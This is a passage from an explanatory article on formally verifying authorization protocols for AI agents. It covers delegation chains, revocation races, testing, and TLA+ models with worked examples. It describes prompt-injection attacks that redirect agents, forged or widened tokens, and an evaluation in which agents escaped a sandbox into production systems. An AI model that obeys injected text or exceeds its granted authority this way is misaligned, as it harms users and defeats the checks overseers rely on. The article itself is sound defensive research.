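# Formal verification of agent authorization protocols: testing, TLA+, Alloy and proof

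## What is an agent authorization protocol, and what must it never allow?

An agent authorization protocol is a set of rules for how an AI agent gets permission to act for somebody else, how it may pass that permission on, and how the permission ends. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and then calls tools (such as a mailbox, a bank's payment interface or a database) or other agents to carry it out. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design or piece of code obeys a stated rule in every case the mathematics covers. It suits authorization fairly well because the rules are short and a single violation can let an agent move money without permission.

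Ordinary programs are easier to authorize than agents because a developer fixes the sequence of calls in advance. In an agent, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a language model chooses that sequence at run time, from text that mixes the user's instructions with web pages, e-mails and tool results. Someone who can plant a sentence in one of those documents may be able to steer the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, point out that the attacker need not defeat any check and only has to redirect the agent, which already holds the permission. They therefore propose moving the authorization decision from the language model to a separate component that treats every proposed action as an untrusted request.

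### How an agent comes to act for a person

For example, a user U asks a planner agent P to handle last month's bills. P splits the job into parts, and a second agent, the worker W, fetches documents for P and sometimes makes payments. The "read" permission allows access to U's bank statements, and the "pay" permission allows sending money from U's account. U, P and W are principals, meaning parties that can hold authority, and a principal's scope is the set of permissions it holds. At the start, scope(U) = {read, pay}, and P and W hold no permissions.

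If U gave P her bank password, P would have far more access than it needs, and U could cut it off only by changing the password, which would cut off every other program too (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, 2026). OAuth, the web's usual framework for delegated access, exists largely to stop people from sharing passwords this way. It gives P an access token instead, a string that stands for a limited grant with a scope and an expiry time. The simplest kind is a bearer token, which works for whoever has it.

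A principal delegates when it passes some or all of its scope to another principal. For example, U delegates {read, pay} to P, and P delegates {read} to W. A delegation graph shows principals as points and delegations as arrows. A chain is one path through the graph, here U → P → W.

Authority ends when a delegation expires or is revoked early. Whoever checks the token can detect expiry with a clock, but has to be told about a revocation. In OAuth, the issuing server applies the policy only when it issues the token, and the receiving server only validates the token. If the token carries its own signed details and the receiving server checks only the signature and expiry time, P can keep using the token after U revokes it. Short lifetimes limit the damage. A user may also need to revoke several tokens at once. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026)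 describes a user who tells her assistant to cancel a picnic it has been planning since Monday. She wants to revoke every permission for the picnic without affecting the assistant's other work, but OAuth's standard revocation request withdraws one token at a time.

The gate is the component that allows or refuses an agent's action. It sits between the agent and the tool, and its guarantees cover only the actions that pass through it. In a recent OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents with a legitimate objective exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which comes from a project that builds an identity layer for agents, concludes from the incident that authority should belong to a task and not to an agent. That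 seems right but incomplete, because an agent that exploits such a flaw has bypassed the gate, and a narrower token helps only where a system still checks for one.

### The protocols as they stand in late 2026

OAuth 2.1 is the base layer. An authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues a token. A resource server, which hosts the data or service, validates the token before allowing access. The specification was still a draft in September 2026, and the working group planned to submit it to the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force in December.

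The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Authorization is optional in the July revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). An MCP server that supports it acts as an OAuth resource server. Clients send a token with every web request, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. The same revision removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, change list, 2026).

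Agent2Agent (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, is a protocol for passing tasks from one agent to another. An agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause its task and request authorization, and the request can pass up a chain of paused tasks until it reaches a person. As AGNTCY stresses, A2A leaves implementers to decide what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

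Signed delegation chains record the history of an agent's authority in the token itself. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes an OAuth extension in which the authorization server signs a record of each delegation, so that a resource server can trace W's authority back to something a person confirmed. The proposal is not a standard, and its March 2026 text had an expiry date of 17 September.

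### Checking one chain, from the last token to the root

AgentCap, built by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, puts a gate in front of MCP servers. Following the developer's rules, a policy engine issues signed tokens, each valid for one action on one resource. Every token has an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A delegated token also has a remaining depth, the number of times it can still be passed on. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts thirty seconds and permits one call, and delegation from a supervisor to a worker can go at most three levels deep.

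Suppose P holds such a token with a budget of 1, an expiry of 12:00:30 and a depth of 3. P delegates it to W with a budget of 1, an expiry of 12:00:20 and a depth of 2. W presents its token to make a payment, and the gate works backwards from that token.

1. W's token must carry P's signature over every field except the signature itself. Had W changed its budget from 1 to 5, the signature would no longer match.
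2. The gate compares W's token with a snapshot of P's limits from the moment of delegation. With a for action, r for resource, b for budget, e for expiry, d for depth, and a prime for the child's values, it requires a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d. This catches cheating by P, whose signature on a token with a budget of 5 would be perfectly genuine.
3. The gate looks up whether anyone has revoked this hop.
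4. It moves one hop towards the root and repeats the signature, attenuation and revocation checks, for as many hops as the chain has. In this example the next token is already the root.
5. The root token must be unrevoked and must carry the policy engine's own signature. Otherwise P could make up a token and delegate it impeccably, and the authority would have come from nowhere.

The whole chain must be valid at the same moment, and the gate never relies on an earlier check of it. If someone revokes P's token, W's payment fails, even though W's token is unchanged. The gate also checks that the token has not expired, that some budget remains, that the agent presenting the token is W, and that the call matches the token's action and resource. These checks are fast, with a median time of about 151 microseconds for a three-level chain.

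AgentCap's tokens are narrower than delegation in general because the action and resource never change along a chain. Each token is a single permission, so P limits W to "read" by handing over the "read" token and keeping the "pay" token. The root of the chain is the policy engine's signature, so tracing the chain back leads to rules that a developer wrote, without any particular person having to agree to this payment. Liu and colleagues want a person at the root, and their token holds a signed record of the text on the user's screen and the button she pressed. But the agent still drafts the rule that the user confirms. In their example, the user asks for "something cheap", and the agent turns that into a limit of $50.

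### Five requirements

A delegation is a triple (x, y, S), in which x passes the set of permissions S to y. It is live from when x makes it until it expires or someone revokes it. An agent's scope is all the permissions that live delegations give it. A person's scope comes from outside the protocol, for example from owning the account.

Attenuation is the rule that nobody passes on more than they have. For every live delegation (x, y, S):

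S ⊆ scope(x)

If P holds only {read}, it cannot delegate {read, pay} to W.

Every authority must also trace to a human root. For every agent y and every permission p in scope(y), there must be a chain of live delegations

h → … → y, with h ∈ Humans and p ∈ S at every arrow

Attenuation does not guarantee this. Suppose U delegates "pay" to P, P delegates it to W, and W delegates it back to P. U then revokes her delegation. P still has "pay" from W, and W still has it from P. Both remaining delegations satisfy S ⊆ scope(x), since {pay} ⊆ {pay}, but neither traces back to a person. Checking back through the tokens, as AgentCap does, would catch the circle if U's revocation had also revoked the root token.

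No action may follow revocation. When the gate accepts an action α, let Used(α) be the delegations in the chain that α relies on, and let Revoked(α) be all the delegations that anyone has revoked by then. The requirement is

Used(α) ∩ Revoked(α) = ∅

Most of the difficulty lies in the words "by then", because U's click and the gate's receiving notice of it are separate events on separate machines. There is also more than one sensible answer to what should happen to W when it has a second, independent source of authority.

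A one-time approval must work once. An approval, in the usage of Zhou and Zhang, is an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation. If Accepted(k) is the set of actions that the gate has let through on the strength of a one-time approval k, then

|Accepted(k)| ≤ 1

Ordinary faults can break this without any attacker. The bank makes the payment, the reply gets lost, and P tries again. A budget of one call, as in AgentCap's banking policy, doesn't guarantee single use, because the attenuation rule compares one child with one parent. P could give two workers a token each with a budget of 1, and both would satisfy b′ ≤ b. Single use then depends on the gate keeping one count for all the tokens that descend from the same approval. Chen and colleagues add that an approval for a high-impact action should name the concrete details, such as the specific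 picnic spot and its price. Without them, the approval might be used on the wrong purchase.

Last, no principal may approve its own request. For every approval k:

approver(k) ≠ requester(k)

A2A has a rule that comes close. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, an agent that pauses its task to ask for authorization must not treat the pause itself as a grant. That stops the crudest form of self-approval. It does not stop P from starting W and having W approve P's payment, so a careful design would probably also exclude every agent whose authority descends from the requester:

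approver(k) ∉ {requester(k)} ∪ Below(requester(k))

Here Below(x) is the set of agents that x can reach along live delegations.

### Safety, liveness and four kinds of evidence

Each of the five requirements is that something bad never happens. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property. Any violation of a safety property can be shown with a finite record of what the system did. For example, if U revokes at step seven and W's payment goes through at step nine, those nine steps prove the violation, and no later step can undo it. The simplest safety properties are invariants, which must be true in every state the system can reach. Attenuation is an invariant because a single snapshot of who holds what is enough to show a violation.

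A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as that every request for approval eventually gets an answer, or that every revocation eventually reaches every gate. No finite record can refute such a property, because the event could still happen later. With a deadline, as in "every revocation reaches every gate within five seconds", it becomes a safety property, which a finite record can refute, provided the record includes the time.

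Safety properties alone are cheap to satisfy. A system that grants nothing and refuses everything meets all five requirements and pays no bills. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran into a mild version of this when their policy analyzer examined a customer-service policy and found a permission, to delete a customer's record, that no agent could ever obtain, because one rule demanded a prerequisite that another rule excluded. (Strictly, whether a permission is obtainable at all is neither a safety nor a liveness question, but a designer has to ask it too.)

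There are four kinds of evidence that a protocol meets such requirements. Three of the descriptions below depend on the difference between the code and a model. A model here is a mathematical description of the protocol's states and steps that leaves out most of the code's detail.

- A test runs the code on chosen inputs and shows what happened on those inputs.
- A model check is a computer search through every state of a model within stated limits, such as three agents and two permissions.
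- A proof about a model covers every size of system that the model describes, but leaves the code aside.
- A proof about code covers the program itself, on stated assumptions about whatever the program relies on, such as the compiler and the cryptography.

Under AgentCap's chain rule, the relation between child and parent is transitive, so if b″ ≤ b′ and b′ ≤ b, then b″ ≤ b, and the same goes for expiry and depth. The last token in a valid chain therefore never exceeds the root's limits, however long the chain is. This is a small proof about a model, but it does not show that the gate's code compares the right fields, in the right order, on every path that leads to a tool. The published evidence for that consists of tests: benchmark runs, a suite of 593 tests, and controlled scenarios in which the gate refused all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or to reuse it in an unrelated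 session.

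## What do unit tests and adversarial tests show?

A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. An adversarial test uses an attack as the input. For example, a test might give the gate a token whose budget W has been changed from 1 to 5, and the test passes if the gate refuses the token. A failure proves that the program doesn't behave as expected, but a pass covers only the input tested, so the tester needs a further argument to claim anything about other inputs.

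### Six hundred attacks on AIP

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tested a new protocol for delegation over MCP and A2A. Each agent that delegates appends a signed block to the token, and the attenuation rule covers permissions, budgets and expiry times. Prakash ran six attacks, a hundred times each:

- An agent with permission to search tries to send e-mail.
- An agent delegates a second time when the root allows only one delegation.
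- An agent presents a token that expired a minute ago.
- A verifier checks a token against an unrelated key.
- An agent delegates without stating a reason, which AIP requires.
- Someone changes a character in the token.

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while a system with unsigned requests rejected none. A system with plain JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed tokens, rejected 67%, because it caught four of the six types of attack but not the extra delegation or the missing reason.

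The comparison with the baselines shows little beyond which checks each design includes. A system that checks nothing can't reject anything, so it was certain to score zero. A plain JWT's two misses were also certain, because it doesn't limit delegation depth or require a reason. The runs do show that AIP's code performs its own checks on these inputs. Prakash also ran 100 cases that tried to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time, and the Python and Rust versions of the verifier both rejected every one.

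None of the six attacks concerns revocation, single-use approval or self-approval. AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and its code doesn't check a revocation list. It sets a budget ceiling on each token, and the verifier doesn't add up what an agent has spent. So AIP's perfect score leaves at least three of the five requirements untested.

### A test that found a missing rule

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested delegation over A2A with an invented health insurance claim. A client asks a patient agent to obtain a reimbursement. The patient agent sets the terms, such as the maximum amount and the beneficiary, and sends the claim to a hospital agent, which validates it and forwards it to an insurance agent. The terms travel with a record of the delegation path. A message authentication code, which is a tag computed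 from the contents and a secret key, protects both. Every component that creates or checks the record shares that key. Each agent also signs its own requests with a private key.

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions, including impersonation, replayed requests and a changed destination. In the other condition, the testers widened the scope that the patient agent delegates to the hospital agent by adding permission to approve the reimbursement, and the path check accepted it. The check compares the participants and the final destination with the expected ones, but it never compares one scope with the next. This single run was enough to show that the code lacked attenuation. The testers ran the path check in isolation, though, and in the full system an outsider who widened the scope would also need the shared key to compute a matching tag.

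In a separate experiment, the hospital agent was given the shared key and made to act dishonestly. It raised the maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the tag and signed a new request with its own private key. Every check passed, including the insurance agent's. The message authentication code worked correctly, since a valid tag only shows that someone with the key produced it. If the patient agent had signed the original terms with its own private key, the hospital agent could have verified the signature but not forged it.

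The EUR 9,000 claim is not among the 15 conditions, because it assumes a stronger attacker. The score of 14 out of 15 therefore depends a good deal on which attackers the testers imagined, and it leaves out this more serious finding.

### Attacks that stay within scope

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built a gate that remembers what an agent has already done in a session. It can refuse combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Muruaga tested it on 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The gate was supposed to allow 23 of them and refuse 76, and it did. The 23 are important because a gate that refuses everything would get the other 76 right. (The benchmark in *SentinelAgent* (2026) goes further in this direction: only 150 of its 516 scenarios are attacks.)

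Muruaga wrote those scenarios, so InjecAgent, a public benchmark with 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, was a harder test. The test begins after the language model has accepted the injected instruction and measures only whether the gate stops the resulting call. The gate blocked all 544 data-stealing cases, in which the agent has to combine two actions. In the 510 direct-harm cases, a single action does the damage, and attack success fell only to 60.4%, or about 308 cases, because the agent had permission for the action.

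The 60.4% is not a bug rate, because a gate can enforce its policy correctly and still allow harm. If U has given P permission to pay bills and an e-mail persuades P to pay a fraudster, the payment can satisfy all five requirements because the policy is too broad to rule it out. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports the same limit in a gate that allowed deletions only inside one directory. No agent deleted anything outside the directory in 1,350 trials, but when a planted instruction named a file inside it, the agent deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials.

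A gate can go further by checking the details of an action. AgentCap can refuse a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on the same 1,054 cases, and with GPT-5.4 as the language model no attack succeeded. This result isn't directly comparable with Muruaga's, because Muruaga assumed that the language model always obeyed the injected instruction. In AgentCap's runs the model could ignore the instruction, which also counted as a failed attack. AgentCap's figures come from only one run per condition.

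These test results depend on the policy as much as on the code. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Another experiment forced the attacker's call into 609 live agent runs, and 18 attacks succeeded. Four deleted files because the rules did not forbid combining reading with deleting. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The protection also lowered the success rate of users' tasks by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 points without it.

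### How much is a row of passes worth?

Suppose each trial draws an attack at random from some population, and the gate wrongly accepts a fraction p of that population. The chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper bound is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Six hundred independent passes would put the failure rate below about 0.5%.

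AIP's 600 attempts do not support that bound. They repeat six attacks, each with one recipe, against a deterministic verifier that always gives the same answer for the same token, key and time. Some details may vary between repeats, such as which character changes, but repeating an attack adds almost no evidence. With n = 6, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%. Even that is generous to AIP, because Prakash did not draw the six attacks at random and AIP has a specific check for each. Donno and colleagues repeated five of their attacks 100 times each and state that the repeats do not estimate the probability of detecting other attacks. The repeats are useful for measuring speed.

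Repetition makes more sense with a language model in the loop, because its answers vary from run to run, but the trials are still not independent. Leong tested 37 language models on prepared conversations in which a notice replaced any unsigned content. In the scenarios with forged content, no attack succeeded in 10,245 responses. Treating every response as an independent trial would give an upper bound of 0.03%. But the responses came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, and counting each combination once gives 4.0%, more than a hundred times as much. Leong adds that even the 74 are not truly independent. (The paper needs some caution in any case. Leong has withdrawn several claims from its first version, and has released no code or data with the second.)

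Random inputs do not solve the problem if they are all easy to refuse. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports that a delegation broker, a component that issues narrowed credentials to agents, accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. By the formula, the failure rate for such forgeries is below 0.0015%. But a randomly forged signature has a negligible chance of being valid under any sound signature scheme. The result shows that the code calls the signature check, which the first few forgeries would have shown nearly as well.

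A more informative test in the same paper used 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an environment of 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average through the broker, compared with all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token. The authors have not released the broker's code, and the paper also presents a commercial product built on the same principles.

A more serious problem with failure rates in security is that attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one token in a million gets through, an attacker who finds it once can use it every time.

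### A million ways to delegate

Even a small protocol has more cases than anyone would write by hand. Take a root and three successive delegates, and let each of them hold any subset of five permissions. Each has 2⁵ = 32 possible scopes, so the number of combinations is

32⁴ = 1,048,576

To count the combinations that attenuate at every hop, consider one permission at a time. If any principal in the chain lacks "pay", everyone after it must lack "pay" as well. So the permission can stop before the root, at the root, or at the first, second or third delegate, which makes five possibilities. The five permissions are independent of each other, so the number of valid combinations is

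5⁵ = 3,125

The gate should accept about 0.3% of the combinations and refuse the other 1,045,451. A suite of 100 tests that widen a scope covers at most about one in ten thousand of those.

In this example, a computer could try every combination. Prakash measured 0.315 milliseconds to verify a token with three delegations in Python, so a million verifications would take about five and a half minutes, plus the time to create the tokens. Ten permissions instead of five would give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which the same computer would need about eleven years to verify. This count leaves out expiry times, budgets, branching delegations and errors that depend on the order of events.

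Nearly all these cases are equivalent if the gate treats every permission in the same way and handles each one separately. Across four principals, a single permission has 2⁴ = 16 patterns of who holds it, of which 5 are valid and 11 are not. Under those conditions, 16 tests are as good as a million, and this is a sensible way to design a suite by hand.

But the equivalence is an assumption about the code. A gate that compares the beginnings of names might treat permission to "pay" as including permission to "payroll", and then the five permissions are no longer equivalent. Leong's experiment contains a real case, in which one version of the directory check accepted any path whose text began with the permitted directory. That included the path of a symbolic link, an entry in one directory that points to another. The text check would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through the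 link. A second check, which followed links before deciding, refused all 34.

### Letting the computer choose the cases

Property-based testing depends less on the tester's imagination. The tester writes a rule that should be true for every input and a generator of random inputs, and a tool runs the code on many of them. QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell, is the classic example. When an input breaks the rule, such tools usually try smaller versions of it until they find a short failing case that a person can understand.

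For the chain above, with S₀ for the root's scope and S₁ to S₃ for the delegates' scopes, the rule is

accept(S₀, S₁, S₂, S₃) ⇔ S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

Suppose a programmer forgets to compare the first delegate with the root. The gate then accepts 32 × 4⁵ = 32,768 combinations, of which 29,643 are wrong, or 2.8% of all possible combinations. A hundred random chains would expose the mistake with a probability of about 94%, even if the tester never thought of it. But a mistake that affects only the chain in which all four principals hold all five permissions would appear about once in a million random chains. That chain might be the most common in practice if developers are careless about narrowing scopes.

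The generator therefore needs as much thought as the rule. A useful generator for this protocol would produce many valid chains, and many that are valid except for one extra permission at one hop. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites several adjustments of this kind by the developers of Cedar, a language for authorization policies, who changed the size and density of the hierarchies their generators produce.

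*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) applies the method to code that enforces agents' permissions. Its tests check seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each, and some of them compare the running system's decisions with those of a 148-line reference program. Two of the properties are that a higher trust level never removes a permission and that a refused instruction stops the rest of the sequence. Here the 3/n rule does apply if the inputs are independent, so 10,000 passes imply a failure rate of at most about 0.03% on the inputs the generator produces. This bound does not cover inputs that the generator rarely or never makes.

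A rule can also relate two runs. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives an example that suits agents well: changing only the natural-language text of a request should leave the authorization decision unchanged. A tester can rewrite the text in thousands of ways, polite or threatening, without having to work out the correct decision for any of them. If the decision changes, the text has influenced it, although it should depend only on structured facts such as the principal, the permission and the resource.

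A fuzzer changes bytes or fields in a valid input, often keeps the changes that reach new parts of the code, and checks for crashes, hangs and wrong decisions. Fuzzing suits the part of a gate that reads tokens. It could look for the malicious tokens that Prakash warns about, whose deeply nested rules could use up the verifier's processor time, and for differences between the signed data and what the program reads from it, which Leong did not test for.

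### Running the real thing

All these methods have an advantage over any model because they run the real code with its real libraries and settings. Leong's tests also caught a program that accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future. The program subtracted the record's timestamp from the current time and refused records older than five minutes. The future record had an age of −600 seconds, so the program accepted it. A model with one perfect clock would never contain such a record. Exploiting the mistake requires a signing key, and the fix rejects any record with an age below −5 seconds. The size of the test battery is misleading, however, because 440 of its 473 entries never reached the gate, and Leong recorded those as unsuccessful attacks by construction.

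Libraries can behave differently even when they implement the same format. AIP's Rust library evaluates a token's rules more thoroughly than its Python library, which Prakash noticed because the Rust library was slower. AIP's tests therefore create tokens in one language, verify them in the other, and check that the decisions agree. A model with a single verification function cannot represent a disagreement between two libraries.

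Tests of running systems may find the most problems in configuration. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% offered their tools without any authentication, and 2,428 used OAuth. The researchers could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, all of which let new clients register automatically. They tried registering a client that sends login codes to an attacker's address, giving the name of a client that had never registered, reusing a login code, and omitting the one-time secret that a client uses to prove it started the login.

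All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and there were 325 flaws in total. The researchers checked each alert by hand and discarded 54 false alarms. They could test only these 119 servers, so the result doesn't mean that every OAuth server for agents is flawed. The work led to nine entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many of the flaws were failures to do what the OAuth specification already requires. A model built from the specification would include the missing checks, so it would pass. One of the servers without authentication was meant for internal use at a company, but anyone who connected to it could read more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

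## What can TLA+ establish about the timing of delegation and revocation?

The usual test of revocation withdraws a permission, makes a call and confirms that the gate refuses it. A gate can pass that test every time and still let a payment through after the user has revoked the permission, because the revocation can fall between checking a call and carrying it out. This kind of race condition is called a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To find one, a tester has to produce the right order of events, often within a few milliseconds.

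TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which the order of events matters. Leslie Lamport created it, and the TLA+ Foundation is now responsible for it (Lamport, *My TLA+ Home Page*, 2025). Its model checker, TLC, examines every state the description allows.

### A payment as states and steps

A TLA+ model represents a run of a system as a sequence of states, as Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+* (2021). A state gives every variable a value, and a step is a pair of successive states. The model defines the possible starting states with an initial condition and the possible steps with a next-state relation.

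The TLA+ Wiki uses a clock as its example. The clock's only variable, hr, can start at any value from 1 to 12. Each step adds 1 to hr, except that 12 goes back to 1. One invariant is that hr always lies between 1 and 12.

The specification below describes U's delegation of "pay" to P. The variable grant records the status of the delegation, and call records the progress of each of P's payment calls. A third variable, late, collects the calls that the system executes after the revocation. A real system does not need late, but the model does because an invariant concerns one state at a time, and a finished payment looks the same whether it was executed before or after the revocation.

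```
---- MODULE Revocation ----
CONSTANT Calls
VARIABLES grant, call, late
vars == <<grant, call, late>>

Init == /\ grant = "none"
        /\ call = [c \in Calls |-> "new"]
        /\ late = {}

Delegate == /\ grant = "none"
            /\ grant' = "live"
            /\ UNCHANGED <<call, late>>

Check(c) == /\ grant = "live"
            /\ call[c] = "new"
            /\ call' = [call EXCEPT ![c] = "checked"]
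            /\ UNCHANGED <<grant, late>>

Revoke == /\ grant = "live"
          /\ grant' = "revoked"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<call, late>>

Execute(c) == /\ call[c] = "checked"
              /\ call' = [call EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]
              /\ late' = IF grant = "revoked"
                         THEN late \cup {c} ELSE late
              /\ UNCHANGED grant

Next == \/ Delegate
        \/ Revoke
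        \/ \E c \in Calls : Check(c) \/ Execute(c)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NoLateCall == late = {}
====
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E c \in Calls` means "for some call c". A prime marks a variable's value after the step. For example, Check(c) can happen only when the delegation is live and the call is new. It changes the call's status to "checked" and changes nothing else. Spec permits any run that starts in Init and in which each step either satisfies Next or changes nothing. The invariant, NoLateCall, is a version of the requirement that no action may follow revocation.

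This specification leaves out P's language model. It allows any call to start at any moment while the delegation is live, so the results hold regardless of what P does or how an attacker has steered it.

### The run that breaks the rule

TLC needs a finite instance, so the user chooses the set of calls, here Calls = {c1}. TLC then searches breadth-first, finding every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. According to *TLC Model Checker*, it keeps a queue of states still to explore, a set of hashes of the states it has already seen, and a record of which state led to which. When a state breaks an invariant, TLC follows that record back to the start and prints the run.

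TLC searches breadth-first, so no run shorter than the one it reports leads to a violation (Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, 2002). With several worker threads, TLC relaxes the search order for speed, and the reported run may be slightly longer than the shortest. The user also has to turn off TLC's deadlock check, which is on by default. It reports any state with no next step as a deadlock, but this protocol is supposed to stop once U has revoked the permission and no calls are pending.

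With one call, the model has eight reachable states, and one of them breaks NoLateCall. TLC returns this run:

| Step | grant | call[c1] | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | new | {} |
| Delegate | live | new | {} |
| Check(c1) | live | checked | {} |
| Revoke | revoked | checked | {} |
| Execute(c1) | revoked | done | {c1} |

U delegates "pay" to P, P's call passes the check, U revokes the delegation, and the payment still goes through. A test that revokes before P calls misses this sequence, because `grant` is already "revoked" at the check, so the gate rejects the call and the test passes.

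### How many orders are there?

Suppose P makes k calls, each with a check followed by an execution, and U revokes once. That makes 2k + 1 events, which have (2k + 1)! orders. Each call's check must come before its execution, which rules out half of the orders for every call. The number left is

(2k + 1)! / 2ᵏ

For one call, the revocation can come before both events, between them, or after both, which gives 3 orders. If it comes first, the gate refuses the call and the second event does nothing. For three calls, there are 630 orders.

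Of the 630 orders, 216 are safe because every call falls wholly before or wholly after the revocation. If all three calls come before it, their six events have 6!/2³ = 90 possible orders, and there are another 90 if all three come after it. If one call comes before and two after, there are 3 ways to choose the first call and 4!/2² = 6 orders for the other two, which makes 18. Two before and one after also makes 18. The other 414 orders are dangerous because at least one call starts before the revocation and ends after it.

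The orders aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of real revocations fail. If the gap between check and execution is five milliseconds and U revokes at a random moment in an hour with one call, the chance of landing in the gap is about 1 in 720,000. A tester who relies on luck will probably never see it. But the gap can be much longer when a call waits in a queue, and an attacker who can delay execution can make it as long as they like.

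For ten calls, the formula gives about 50 quadrillion orders. TLC doesn't have to check each one, because different orders often lead to the same state. With three calls, the 630 orders pass through only 92 states.

### Making the check and the payment one step

One repair is to merge Check and Execute into a single action, Pay(c), which has the conditions of Check and the effects of Execute. The revocation can then come before or after a payment, but not during it. With three calls, the repaired model has 17 reachable states, and none contains a late call.

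In a real system, a programmer has to make that step indivisible. The bank could read the permission and record the payment in one database transaction, so that a revocation arriving during the transaction has to wait until it finishes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a study of agents whose permission can end during a task, also calls for the service to check authority when it commits the action. Notices and status tools helped the agents follow the authorization rule, but a revocation can come after an agent's last check. Zhou and Zhang apply the same idea to quantities. If checking the remaining quantity and reserving it are separate steps, two purchasing agents could both reserve the last item.

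In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), one component certifies an action at time t₁, and another checks the live state again before executing it at t₂. The paper presents this as closing the gap between check and action, but the second check only shortens it unless that check and the action are a single step. Otherwise, TLC would still find a run in which authority is revoked between them.

Expiry is harder to handle than revocation because a database can make a revocation wait for a payment to finish, but it can't delay an expiry. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* notes that even if the check happens at the point of commitment, the physical write can finish just after the permission expires.

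The repair also assumes that the permission and the payment are in the same place. Often U revokes the permission at an authorization server, while the bank's gate checks its own copy. A model of that arrangement needs two steps in place of the first model's Revoke: the server records the revocation, and later the gate updates its copy. NoLateCall then fails in three steps, even with an indivisible Pay. U delegates, the server records the revocation, and the bank pays because its old copy still permits it. Whether that run is a violation depends on which of the two steps counts as the revocation.

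### When is a revocation complete?

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, separate six stages that systems tend to report under one name:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the issuer's system queues a signed notice of it.
- C2: a receiver acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- C4: every gate concerned has started to refuse, and has confirmed this with a receipt.
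- C5: no forbidden action takes effect through any of those gates during a stated period.

The Revoke step in a TLA+ model could represent any stage from C0 to C4. An indivisible Pay satisfies NoLateCall if Revoke means C4 but violates it if Revoke means C0. A claim that a model checker found no action after revocation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the modeller chose.

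Liu, Yu and Zhang show that C3 is too early to declare a revocation complete. Two runs can have identical records up to that stage but end differently. In the first, every gate receives the revocation message and blocks the calls it should. In the second, the message to one gate is lost, and a call goes through. A program that checks only the records up to C3 must give both runs the same verdict. If it declares the revocation complete, the verdict is wrong for the second run, and if it doesn't, it can never confirm the first.

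They also produced the second run on real machines, using sixteen servers with eight gates and two receivers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent notices to the receivers, and each receiver passed them to four of the gates. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gates. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so everything up to C3 looked normal, but its four gates still carried out all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of servers. Without the block, no revoked call got through.

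The figure of 112 reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the gates, and they don't offer it as an estimate of how often such failures occur. They also tested a live agent that could react to what happened. With the fault in place, it made 344 further calls after the revocation, and 145 of them changed files or a database. When the gates refused properly, it made 31 further calls, none of which had any effect. The agent completed 4 of its 60 tasks, so the experiment shows what an agent may attempt after a revocation but gives little evidence about agents doing useful work.

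### Letting pending calls finish

In another repair, the gate stops accepting new calls when U asks to revoke, and confirms the revocation once the pending calls have finished. Two steps replace Revoke:

```
Ask == /\ grant = "live"
       /\ grant' = "closing"
       /\ UNCHANGED <<call, late>>

Revoke == /\ grant = "closing"
          /\ \A c \in Calls : call[c] # "checked"
          /\ grant' = "revoked"
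          /\ UNCHANGED <<call, late>>
```

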